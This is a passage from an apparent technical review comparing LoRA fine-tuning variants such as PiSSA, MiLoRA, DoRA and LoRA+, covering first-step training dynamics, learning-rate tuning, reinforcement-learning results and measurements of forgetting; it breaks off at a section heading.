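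Because PiSSA and MiLoRA add BA to a residual matrix, their total change from W0 can have rank up to 2r. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no starting point allows a higher rank if the model begins unchanged, and that starts such as PiSSA's allow some changes of rank 2r if the matrix is large enough to have that rank.

The higher rank doesn't add degrees of freedom. A and B contain (d + k)r numbers, but r² of them are redundant, because multiplying A by an invertible r by r matrix and B by its inverse leaves BA the same. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, plain LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA therefore all have 130,816 degrees of freedom, compared with 261,120 for plain LoRA at rank 32. The weight matrices PiSSA can reach are those plain LoRA can reach, all shifted by the same amount.

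By the same count, VeRA at rank 16 can vary the matrix in at most 4,112 independent ways, and DoRA can vary it in up to 4,096 more ways than plain LoRA. LoRA+ can reach the same matrices as plain LoRA.

Two methods can be able to reach the same weights and still train differently. For the weight matrix diag(3,1) at rank 1, PiSSA and OLoRA freeze the same residual matrix, so they can reach the same weights. But they split the factor of 3 differently between A and B, which affects training from the first step.

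### The first step of training

Suppose that s = 1, and let G again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η replaces B with B − ηGAᵀ and A with A − ηBᵀG. Multiplying these out and subtracting the old product gives

−η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²GAᵀBᵀG

When η is small, the last term is negligible, which leaves the approximation used earlier to explain LoRA-GA. The term BBᵀG comes from training A, and GAᵀA comes from training B. Full fine-tuning would change the weights by −ηG, so LoRA's first step is a filtered version of that change, and the starting values of A and B determine the filter.

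In a two-by-two example, W0 = diag(3,1) and every entry of G is 1. PiSSA starts with B as the column (√3, 0) and A as the row (√3, 0), so BBᵀ and AᵀA both equal diag(3,0). BBᵀG then has rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), GAᵀA has rows (3, 0) and (3, 0), and their sum has rows (6, 3) and (3, 0). For MiLoRA, diag(0,1) replaces diag(3,0). Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, so only GAᵀA remains. Here its A is the row (0.6, 0.8), standing in for a random unit vector.

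Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves each entry of A and B with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate η. For PiSSA, the change in BA per unit of learning rate then has rows (2√3, √3) and (√3, 0).

The table gives the size of each first change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, per unit of learning rate:

| Method | Rows of the first change under gradient descent, divided by −η | Size, gradient descent | Size, Adam |
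|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | (6, 3) and (3, 0) | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| MiLoRA | (0, 1) and (1, 2) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Plain LoRA | (0.84, 1.12) and (0.84, 1.12) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At the same learning rate, PiSSA's first Adam step is three times as large as plain LoRA's. Dividing PiSSA's learning rate by three makes the steps equal in size, but no learning rate makes them point in the same direction. PiSSA's step does not change the bottom-right entry, which holds the weak component, and MiLoRA's does not change the top-left entry, which holds the strong one. These two steps are about 71 degrees apart at any learning rate. A new starting point changes both the direction of training and its effective step size, and retuning the learning rate can undo only the change in step size.

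OLoRA starts from the same product as PiSSA, but its first step is even larger, at 13.5 for gradient descent and 5.1 for Adam.

MiLoRA's position in the table depends on a trailing singular value of 1. If the value were 0.01, the two sizes would be 0.024 and 0.24, well below plain LoRA's. Real models may be closer to the table. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that the loss at the starting point curved about ten times as sharply for PiSSA as for plain LoRA, and about twice as sharply for MiLoRA as for plain LoRA.

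Neither method is faster on every dataset, even in this tiny example, because the results also depend on G, and so on the data. If the data required a change only to the weak component (G = diag(0,1)), PiSSA's first step under gradient descent would be zero and MiLoRA's would have size 2. If G were diag(1,0), PiSSA's step would have size 6 and MiLoRA's would be zero. Gradients in a real model touch every component to some extent, so neither method would stall completely.

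Plain LoRA has a different limitation at the start. Because B starts at zero, the first step changes only B and can use only the input directions already in A. Li and colleagues count 65,280 of the 130,816 independent ways to vary BA in the 4096 by 4096 example as unavailable until A begins to change. Meng and colleagues observed what looks like the same effect in practice. Plain LoRA's gradients rose over the first few steps and then fell, while PiSSA's stayed larger throughout training.

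### Direction or size?

*PiSSA* attributes the method's success to training the leading components. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) argues that the main advantage comes from the singular values that PiSSA puts into A and B, which make the updates larger. If so, plain LoRA should get much of the same advantage from a higher learning rate.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, attribute failures in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to direction and size together. In this kind of training, a fixed rule, such as a check of the final number, scores the model's answers. In the paper's experiments, the reward collapsed under both PiSSA and MiLoRA, and the gradients and the drift in the model's output probabilities were both much larger than with plain LoRA.

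Their remedy starts B at zero and fills A with either the leading or the trailing singular directions of W0, without the singular values. On diag(3,1), A would be (1, 0) or (0, 1). If every entry of G is 1, the first steps from these two starting points are perpendicular and both have size 1.4. Both versions did better than plain LoRA on mathematical reasoning. Since leading and trailing directions both worked once the singular values were removed, size seems a likelier cause of the collapse than direction. However, the remedy also resets B to zero, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size.

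It is less clear whether the starting directions still matter at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained updates were concentrated in the components where each method had started. But they define the update as (alpha/r)BA, which for PiSSA and MiLoRA includes the starting components. Unless they subtracted those first, an untrained adapter would show the same concentration.

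There is a better theoretical reason to expect a lasting effect. In the limit of very small gradient-descent steps, with equal learning rates for A and B, the matrix

BᵀB − AAᵀ

never changes during training. Li and colleagues derive this as a mild extension of earlier results. On diag(3,1) it equals 0 for PiSSA (3 − 3), −8 for OLoRA (1 − 9) and −1 for plain LoRA (0 − 1). PiSSA and OLoRA can therefore never arrive at the same A and B, although they start from the same product. With ordinary step sizes the quantity drifts, and the result does not cover Adam, so it gives only a rough guide to most real runs.

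*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) concludes that in plain LoRA, with the learning rate set to keep training stable, A stays close to its random start as the rank grows, and most of the learning happens in B. A's starting directions would then matter throughout training, at least at high rank.

### Rescaling invariances

Some settings that look different produce exactly the same training run. In plain LoRA, four settings control the size of the steps: alpha, the scale of A's random starting values, the learning rate for A and the learning rate for B. Thinking Machines point out that with Adam two of the four are redundant. For any positive numbers p and q, the model learns in the same way if the experimenter

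- multiplies both A's starting scale and A's learning rate by p,
- multiplies B's learning rate by q, and
- divides alpha by pq.

This happens because Adam's steps do not depend on the scale of the gradient. The first two changes make A exactly p times as large and B exactly q times as large at every step, and the smaller alpha cancels both. This is strictly true only if the small constant in Adam's formula is zero or the experimenter rescales it too.

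Only two combinations of the four settings then matter. The first is the product of alpha, A's starting scale and B's learning rate, which sets how fast the model changes at first. The second is A's starting scale divided by A's learning rate, which sets roughly how many steps A needs to move away from its start. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, standard software starts the entries of A at values up to 1/64, or about 0.016. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam would need about 156 steps in the same direction to move an entry that far.

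In LoRA+, quadrupling B's learning rate multiplies the initial speed by four and leaves the second combination unchanged, as quadrupling alpha does. If the experimenter then divides both learning rates by four to restore the original speed, B's rate returns to its original value and A's falls to a quarter of its original value. The only lasting difference is that A now needs about 625 steps instead of 156 to move away from its start.

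Li and colleagues prove that LoRA+ and a larger alpha are exactly equivalent if both runs see the data in the same order, use the same learning-rate schedule and the same random dropout, and don't clip gradients. The exceptions already mentioned, weight decay and Adam's small constant, still apply. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a ratio of λ between the two learning rates is equivalent to multiplying alpha by √λ.

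Under those conditions, a plain LoRA run with a different alpha would reproduce any result obtained with LoRA+, whether in accuracy, refusals or a planted trait. LoRA+ therefore does not give safety researchers an independent check on a finding from plain LoRA. It may not improve accuracy either. Thinking Machines could not improve on equal learning rates and an alpha of 32 in their own experiments.

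The invariance also holds for nonzero starts if the experimenter rescales B's starting values along with its learning rate. For PiSSA on diag(3,1), starting A and B at length √3 with s = 1 is the same as starting them at length 1 with s = 3 and dividing both learning rates by √3. At higher ranks, each component has its own singular value, so no single value of s can replace them all. PiSSA then trains the strongest components with the largest effective steps, and a single learning rate cannot make those steps equal.

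Cutting PiSSA's learning rate by a factor of three matches its first Adam step to plain LoRA's, but it may also make the difference in direction last longer. After the cut, PiSSA's A has length √3 and moves a third as fast as plain LoRA's A, which has length 1. PiSSA therefore needs about five times as many steps to turn away from its starting direction.

How variants compare may also depend on the length of training. In plain LoRA, changes to A have almost no effect while B is still small, so the effective learning rate rises as B grows. By the end of Thinking Machines' full supervised runs, B was larger than A, as measured by the largest singular value. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the best LoRA learning rate is about 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in runs of under about 100 steps, compared with 10 times in longer runs. PiSSA starts with A and B equally large and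 has no such warm-up. Learning rates that make PiSSA and plain LoRA comparable in a long run might therefore not do so in a short one.

### Starting A or B at zero

*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) shows that swapping plain LoRA's starting values, so that A is zero and B is random, changes how high the learning rate can go in wide networks. This happens even though BA still starts at zero and the reachable weights stay the same.

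If n is again the width, one Adam step can change each output of A by about ηn, because n small effects add up, as in the argument for LoRA+. What happens next depends on B:

- If B starts at zero, its entries are only about η in size after a step. The output of BA is then about η × ηn = η²n, which stays bounded as n grows if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- If B starts at random values of ordinary size, the output changes by about ηn, and η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

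For a width of 4,096, these factors are 1/64 and 1/4,096. Unknown constants multiply both factors, so the theory predicts a trend with width but not a ratio for any particular model.

When B starts at zero and the learning rate is as high as stability allows, the numbers passing from A to B grow with √n and may cause numerical errors. The best rate should therefore be somewhat below the maximum. When A starts at zero instead, the learning rate has to be so low that B hardly trains.

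The experiments mostly agree with this. In a small synthetic network, the best learning rate was higher with B at zero once the width reached about 512. For RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 90.69% with B at zero, at a best learning rate of 0.00008, and 89.47% with A at zero, at 0.00001. On QNLI, an easier task, B at zero also gave better accuracy, but the best learning rate was the same for both. The same was true for Llama-7B on a set of instructions, though the gain was slight. Hayou and colleagues suggest that the width was too small or that the constants differ between tasks. Either is possible, but a higher learning rate cannot explain the gain in those cases.

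Some later work starts neither matrix at zero. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) studies such starts using similar definitions of stable and efficient learning. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) describes a challenge to zero starts based on robustness, or whether training stays stable when the learning rate is not ideal. When all methods are compared at the same learning rate, that rate will be a poor one for some of them. A more robust start would do well in such a comparison even if its best performance were no better than plain LoRA's.

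### Where the theory stops

The width analysis assumes a single training example, as the theory behind LoRA+ does, and a single trainable layer. It measures learning by how much the layer's output changes, regardless of what the change is. Hayou and colleagues acknowledge that it supports no conclusions about generalization. Theoretical predictions can be far off even for learning rates. Thinking Machines tried to derive the ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and got the model's width divided by twice alpha. That gives 64 for a width of 4,096 and an alpha of 32, but the ratio they measured was about 10 for every model.

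Effects on refusals and planted traits are even harder to predict. The first-step formula takes G as given, so it describes how a variant filters the gradient from a harmful dataset, but not which components that gradient falls in. To predict whether PiSSA or MiLoRA would damage refusals more, a researcher would need to know how the gradient divides between leading and trailing components, and which of those components the model uses to refuse. A model also has hundreds of adapted matrices that act together, and a small change in the weights may or may not turn a refusal into an answer.

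The theory predicts that, at the same learning rate, PiSSA will usually move the weights further than plain LoRA in the same number of steps. Its larger steps alone may cause it to implant a harmful trait sooner or weaken refusals more. A difference that remains when each method uses its own best learning rate would be better evidence that the starting directions matter.

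## Accuracy comparisons with the learning rate tuned for each method

The papers that introduced PiSSA and DoRA reported large gains in accuracy over plain LoRA. Most of that advantage disappeared in later experiments with the learning rate tuned separately for each method, and the remaining differences were usually under 2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning may be an exception, but every method used the same learning rate in the main comparisons there.

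### The gains first reported

Lee and colleagues cite early claims that PiSSA beat plain LoRA by about 10 points on GSM8K with Llama models, and that DoRA beat it by 37.2 points on commonsense reasoning. The DoRA figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured 77.96% for DoRA and 40.74% for plain LoRA at rank 8 on LLaMA-7B. At rank 32, plain LoRA scored 74.7% and DoRA led by less than 4 points. Reducing the rank from 32 to 8 should not lower plain LoRA's score by 34 points, so its low-rank runs had probably failed to train properly. Lee and colleagues saw no such drop in runs with tuned learning rates, at ranks as low as 4.

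Lee and colleagues audited 64 papers that proposed a LoRA variant and compared it with plain LoRA, to see how often plain LoRA had been adequately tuned. Of these, 54 had appeared at major conferences or in journals, and the rest were recent or often-cited preprints. A paper counted as tuning the learning rate only if it ran plain LoRA at three or more rates on a decoder-only model, the kind that writes text one token at a time. By this standard, 18 papers tuned the rate and 46 did not, including those that introduced PiSSA and DoRA. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. Lee and colleagues describe the 46 as using a fixed learning rate, which slightly overstates the problem because at least one of them, the LoRA-GA paper, tried two.

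A poorly tuned baseline leaves a claimed gain untested, but the gain may still be real. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the comparisons again.

### A search over learning rates

Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants. PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA and Init[AB] change the starting values. Init[AB] fills both A and B with random numbers and subtracts their product from W0. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change the form of the update. GraLoRA divides the weight matrix into a grid of blocks and gives each block its own small pair of matrices. RandLoRA adds up many frozen random pairs, so the total can have full rank, and trains only their scaling. LoFT changes the optimizer so that its steps are closer to those of full fine-tuning. They left out VeRA because it trains far fewer parameters than the others, and they did not test LoRA+.

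The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. For each method and task, the search covered four learning rates per factor of ten, over at least a hundredfold range. In some settings it also included batch sizes from 16 to 128 and ranks from 4 to 256. Alpha always equalled the rank, so the scaling factor was 1.

The table shows how far apart the best and worst methods were once each had its best rate:

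| Model and task | Variants compared with plain LoRA | Gap in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | All nine | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA, Init[AB] | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA, Init[AB] | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA, Init[AB] | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA, Init[AB] | 1.81 |

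All nine variants also ran on commonsense reasoning with Gemma-3-1B, where every method peaked at about 37%. On instruction following with Qwen3-0.6B, plain LoRA reached 28.2% and DoRA 27.4%.

The largest gaps are in the Llama experiments, which had only one run per setting, while the smaller models had three. On code with Llama-2-7B, plain LoRA came last at batch size 128, 1.75 points behind Init[AB]. At batch size 16, Init[AB] led plain LoRA by only 0.52 points, and PiSSA and MiLoRA both scored below plain LoRA. Because the ranking changes with the batch size, these results are poor evidence that one method is better.

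Each score is the method's best result on the test questions anywhere in the search, so it slightly overstates the method's accuracy. This bias should be similar for all the methods, because they had the same choice of learning rates. The results do not prove that the methods are equally accurate, since a true advantage of 1 point could easily go undetected in the Llama runs. But they do rule out a general advantage of 10 points, let alone 37.

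### How a shared learning rate misleads

The mathematics results for Gemma-3-1B show how a shared-rate comparison can favour either method. The table gives accuracy in per cent at rank 128 and batch size 128, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.0002 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.00036 | 18.6 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
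| 0.00063 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| 0.0011 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| 0.002 | 17.0 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 13.9 |

At a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA leads plain LoRA by 3.7 points, and a paper that tested only this rate would present PiSSA as a clear improvement. At 0.0011, plain LoRA leads by 3.4 points. When each method uses its best rate, PiSSA scores 20.7 and plain LoRA 20.3, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The pattern is milder for MiLoRA, which leads plain LoRA at low rates and trails it slightly at 0.0011.

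DoRA's scores are within half a point of plain LoRA's at every learning rate up to 0.0011, so comparing the two at a shared rate does little harm, at least in this setting. The result of comparing either method with PiSSA at a shared rate, however, depends heavily on which rate is used.

A very high learning rate can also exaggerate the difference between methods. On Llama-2-7B at rank 128 and batch size 128, plain LoRA scored zero in mathematics at a rate of 0.0011, while PiSSA scored 27.8%. Both methods reach about 35% at a suitable rate. PiSSA tolerated the excessive rate better in this test, which is useful to someone who cannot tune the rate, but the 28-point gap does not show which method can learn more.

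Copying the learning rate from an earlier LoRA paper instead of tuning it is risky, because the best rate also depends on the batch size. For plain LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, the best rate was 0.0002 at batch size 16 and 0.0011 at batch size 128. The learning rate affected the score much more than the batch size did. With the rate fixed at 0.00002, PiSSA scored at most 16.1% across the three batch sizes tested, but with a tuned rate it reached about 20.6% at each.

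### Curvature and the best learning rate

Lee and colleagues trace the differences in the best rate to the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η replaces θ with

(1 − ηλ)θ

If the curvature λ is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in a single step. A rate of 0.3 multiplies θ by −2, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far from it. In general, the ideal rate is 1/λ, and training diverges above 2/λ. Ten times the curvature makes both rates ten times smaller.

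A real model has many directions, each with its own curvature. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, which limits how high the learning rate can go. Lee and colleagues estimated this value at the start of training, one layer at a time, using 500 mathematics examples and counting only the entries of A and B. The table compares the results for one type of attention matrix in Qwen3-0.6B with the best learning rates from the search:

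| Variant | Curvature relative to plain LoRA | Best rate relative to plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | About 2 times | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | About 2 times | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | About 10 times | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | Up to 100 times | 18 times lower |

PiSSA, whose large starting matrices amplify each step, fits the simple theory almost perfectly, but the other rows suggest that this is partly luck. Curvature up to 100 times higher lowered the best learning rate by a factor of only 18, and on Gemma-3-1B at batch size 128, PiSSA's best learning rate was about a third of plain LoRA's rather than a tenth.

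The theory describes plain gradient descent near a minimum, but these runs used a version of Adam, and the curvature at the start of training may not persist. The curvature measurement therefore seems best used as a guide to where a learning-rate search should begin. It is fast enough for that purpose, taking about ten minutes per layer on a single graphics card. Lee and colleagues did not analyse DoRA, GraLoRA, RandLoRA or LoFT in this way, because these methods' curvature may diverge from plain LoRA's only later in training.

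### Rank and the length of training

The methods also performed nearly equally when Lee and colleagues varied the rank. On Gemma-3-1B, the gap between methods was at most 1.67 points on mathematics and 2.15 on code at every rank from 4 to 256. Some variants did slightly better at particular ranks.

PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points on mathematics at ranks of 32 and below, nearly caught up at rank 64, and led by 0.22 points at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to show the opposite pattern, with a small lead at low ranks that disappeared at higher ones. DoRA's largest gains over plain LoRA came at rank 8, where it led by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on code. The original DoRA result at rank 8 also favored DoRA, but the gain was much larger.

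The Llama-2-7B results support only part of this. On mathematics, PiSSA again trailed by about 1 point at rank 8 and was level at rank 128. DoRA led plain LoRA on mathematics by 0.5 to 0.7 points at ranks 8, 32 and 128. On code, DoRA trailed by 2.3 points at rank 8 and led by 0.75 at rank 128, so any advantage it has at low rank does not extend to every task.

Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate for plain LoRA fell as the rank rose, and was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256. They raised alpha along with the rank, so their updates grew at higher ranks and needed a lower rate. A study that varies the rank at a fixed learning rate can therefore miss the benefit of higher ranks, and they suspect that several earlier papers did. Their result is consistent with the Thinking Machines finding that the early learning curves hardly depend on rank, because Thinking Machines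 divided alpha by the rank.

Lee and colleagues also varied the length of training for Gemma-3-1B, using from 5,000 to 395,000 mathematics examples and one to three passes through the data. All the methods improved at about the same pace with longer training.

The search covered no model above 13 billion parameters, and it kept the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up period and the choice of adapted layers the same throughout, mostly following the PiSSA paper. It measured only performance on the target tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some variants may reduce forgetting, which they did not test, so two methods with the same accuracy could still differ in what the model retains.

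### An independent sweep

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion using different software and more methods. They tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on text generation, text classification and image classification. For text generation, they trained Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 with a scaling factor of 2 and tried eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001.

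At the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.82%. This 11-point gap is as large as the gain first claimed for PiSSA, but it disappeared at higher rates. With the rate tuned for each method, the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and plain LoRA scored 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of the 1,319 in the test set.

The tie fits the theory that LoRA+ is almost equivalent to plain LoRA with a larger alpha. LoRA+ has little left to improve once both methods have a suitable learning rate. The result also covers a method that Lee and colleagues left out of their experiments. The original LoRA+ paper was one of the 18 in their audit that did tune plain LoRA's learning rate.

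On the HumanEval programming problems, only RandLoRA and RaSA, which shares part of its low-rank matrices across layers, beat plain LoRA, both by small margins. He and colleagues used a single random seed, so these leads and many of the other variants' small deficits could be due to chance.

Their other tests suggest that some variants mainly help a model learn faster. The gaps between methods narrowed when training included more steps, whether through more data or smaller batches. At a fixed learning rate, raising the batch size to 256 left fewer steps and cut plain LoRA's score from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA held up well. But LoRA-GA's score fell from 72.02% to 51.33% when the experimenters turned on dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the input during training. LoRA-GA computes its starting values without dropout, so they don't suit the inputs the layer receives once dropout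 is on. A comparison that copied plain LoRA's dropout setting would have made LoRA-GA look far worse than it is.

### LoRA-One as a possible exception

A few variants have beaten plain LoRA in their own papers even after a search over learning rates. Lee and colleagues give the example of LoRA-One, whose paper reported a gain of about 2 points on a Llama model. That paper is one of only two in their audit that tuned both the learning rate and the batch size for plain LoRA, though it did not vary the rank.

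Like LoRA-GA, LoRA-One initializes A and B from the first gradient on the new data. It uses the r leading singular components for both matrices, whereas LoRA-GA uses the next r for one of them. LoRA-One divides the components' singular values by the largest one and puts the square roots of the results into A and B, so the starting product is a scaled-down version of the first step that full fine-tuning would take. Because this step is already in a useful direction, LoRA-One does not subtract it from W0, and the model begins training slightly changed.

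The LoRA-One paper argues that LoRA-GA's second set of components traps one matrix in the wrong directions. He et al. doubt this because the argument assumes that one matrix is zero at the start of training, and in LoRA-GA neither is.

The 2-point gain reported for LoRA-One deserves more weight than a gain over an untuned baseline. But it is close to the largest gaps that Lee and colleagues found among tuned methods, and they did not test LoRA-One. A replication at several ranks, with repeated runs, would show whether LoRA-One is a true exception.

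### Reinforcement learning

The searches by Lee and He and their colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 12 methods in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a fixed rule scores the model's own answers. They concluded that researchers should stop using plain LoRA for RLVR.

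They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely relative to the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 | |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | |
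| Plain LoRA | 42.5 | 54.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 55.0 |
| LoRA+ | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| rsLoRA | 42.3 | |
| VeRA | 40.7 | |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | |

Yin and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of tuning the rate for each one. In a small side experiment, they tried lower rates but no higher ones, and they did not test every variant. They also used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines found that the best rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of the best rate for plain LoRA. DoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that DoRA is better.

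DoRA's lead over plain LoRA is harder to explain by the shared learning rate. The two methods did best at nearly the same rates in the supervised experiments, so a shared rate should not favour either by much. The rsLoRA result also suggests that a higher rate would not have helped plain LoRA. At rank 32, rsLoRA is plain LoRA with a scaling factor 5.7 times as large, which with Adam acts much like a higher learning rate, and it scored no better. But LoRA+ also amounts to plain LoRA with a larger alpha, and it scored 1.6 points more than rsLoRA. Part of DoRA's 4-point lead could be similar variation, and on the 7-billion-parameter model the lead was only 0.2 points.

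PiSSA's collapse is too large to be chance. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLVR mostly changed weights outside the leading components, and argue that PiSSA works against this by training the leading ones. By that account MiLoRA, which starts in the trailing components, should have done well. It improved at first but later collapsed too, and its final updates were concentrated in the leading components. Yin and colleagues suggest that MiLoRA's starting matrices are too close to zero to keep training in the trailing directions. This explanation must be incomplete, because plain LoRA did not collapse even though its product BA starts at exactly zero.

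PiSSA may have failed partly because the learning rate was too high for it, but no failure this severe appeared in supervised training. On Qwen3-0.6B, at the best rate for plain LoRA, PiSSA scored 43.8% against plain LoRA's 49.6%. Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive to a high rate. If a few large steps damage the model so badly that all eight of its answers to most problems are wrong, those problems provide no correct answers to reinforce, and the model may never recover. Zhang and colleagues found that both leading and trailing directions worked once they removed the singular values, which also suggests that step size matters. Running PiSSA and MiLoRA at a tenth of the rate would be a simple test, but Yin and colleagues did not report one.

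Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, offer a second comparison of DoRA with plain LoRA, again at a shared learning rate of 0.00001. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. At rank 16, DoRA scored 84.0% and plain LoRA 76.2%, but two more DoRA runs with different random seeds scored 76.6% and 62.5%. DoRA's scores therefore varied by 21.5 points, nearly three times its initial 7.8-point lead. They report only one plain LoRA run at that rank. On an easier set of mathematics problems, plain LoRA led by 2.5 points.

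Kazakov and Javat also found that plain LoRA collapsed at high rank, from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128, and they describe DoRA as more stable. However, they did not train DoRA above rank 64, so they never tested it at the ranks where plain LoRA failed in the main experiment. They report that Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model and different training settings, and they acknowledge that tuning the learning rate for each rank could change the rank at which LoRA collapses. DoRA's advantage in reinforcement learning is still plausible, but it has not yet been shown in a tuned comparison with several seeds for each method.

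## Measurements of how much each variant forgets

PiSSA forgets more than plain LoRA in almost every language-model comparison, including the most careful one, which gave each method its own learning rate. DoRA forgets about as much as plain LoRA. MiLoRA, which is meant to preserve the model's existing knowledge, usually forgets more than plain LoRA but less than PiSSA. Comparisons at a shared learning rate show much larger differences, some of which disappear with tuning.

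### PEFT-Arena's comparison at one learning rate

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 50,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 23,000 medical ones. They measured target performance with tests of the new subject, and general ability by averaging scores on three unrelated tests of following instructions, answering factual questions and solving reasoning puzzles.

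The table gives the change in each score for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points. KeepLoRA is a LoRA variant that keeps its updates away from the leading components of W0. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies W0 by a trained rotation instead of adding BA to it, so it is not a LoRA variant.

| Method | Mathematics score | General ability after mathematics | Medical score | General ability after medicine |
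|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | +7.03 | −6.72 | +1.69 | −10.91 |
| MiLoRA, rank 8 | +7.30 | −9.35 | +0.48 | −11.09 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | +9.23 | −22.19 | −20.19 | −28.92 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | +5.23 | −3.22 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| VeRA, rank 256 | +4.13 | +0.28 | −17.85 | +0.04 |
| OFT, block size 32 | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
| Full fine-tuning | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |

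Every method except full fine-tuning trained at a learning rate of 0.0002, and each number comes from a single run.

After training on mathematics, PiSSA lost almost three times as much general ability as LoRA. But its medical score also fell after medical training, and on the Llama model its mathematics score fell from 27.80% to 0.67% after mathematics training. These look more like failed runs than cases where the model forgot old abilities while learning new ones. The likely cause is the learning rate, which was ten times the one Meng and colleagues used when they introduced PiSSA.

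The 1-point gap between LoRA and DoRA is too small to interpret, because it comes from a single run of each method and LoRA's own results vary by more than that between ranks. When Huang and colleagues trained LoRA on mathematics at different ranks, the loss of general ability rose from 5.31 points at rank 4 to 7.75 at rank 8 and 12.06 at rank 16, then fell to 8.76 at rank 32. After medical training, LoRA and DoRA lost the same amount.

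VeRA kept all of the model's general ability on Qwen, but it had only about a fourteenth as many trainable parameters as LoRA and learned less mathematics. Its medical score fell 18 points, which is odd because a method that learns too little should leave the score roughly where it started. Perhaps training changed how the model presented its answers without improving them.

Scores on the general tests also depend on the form of the answer. After mathematics training on the Llama model, LoRA at rank 8 scored 12.23% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the form the scoring program accepts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 58.41%, only about 4 points below VeRA. The general tests also limited the context to 1,024 tokens, while training responses ran to as many as 8,192, so some models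 may have run out of room before reaching an answer. A model that no longer answers in the requested form has lost a useful ability, but it may still have its earlier knowledge.

The kind of training mattered more than most choices of variant. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics with reinforcement learning, LoRA at rank 8 gained 11.63 points on mathematics and 1.30 points in general ability. When they trained it on example answers instead, general ability fell by 7.75 points. Full fine-tuning and OFT showed the same pattern. On medicine, LoRA benefited less from reinforcement learning and still lost 4.17 points of general ability.

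### The comparison with tuned learning rates

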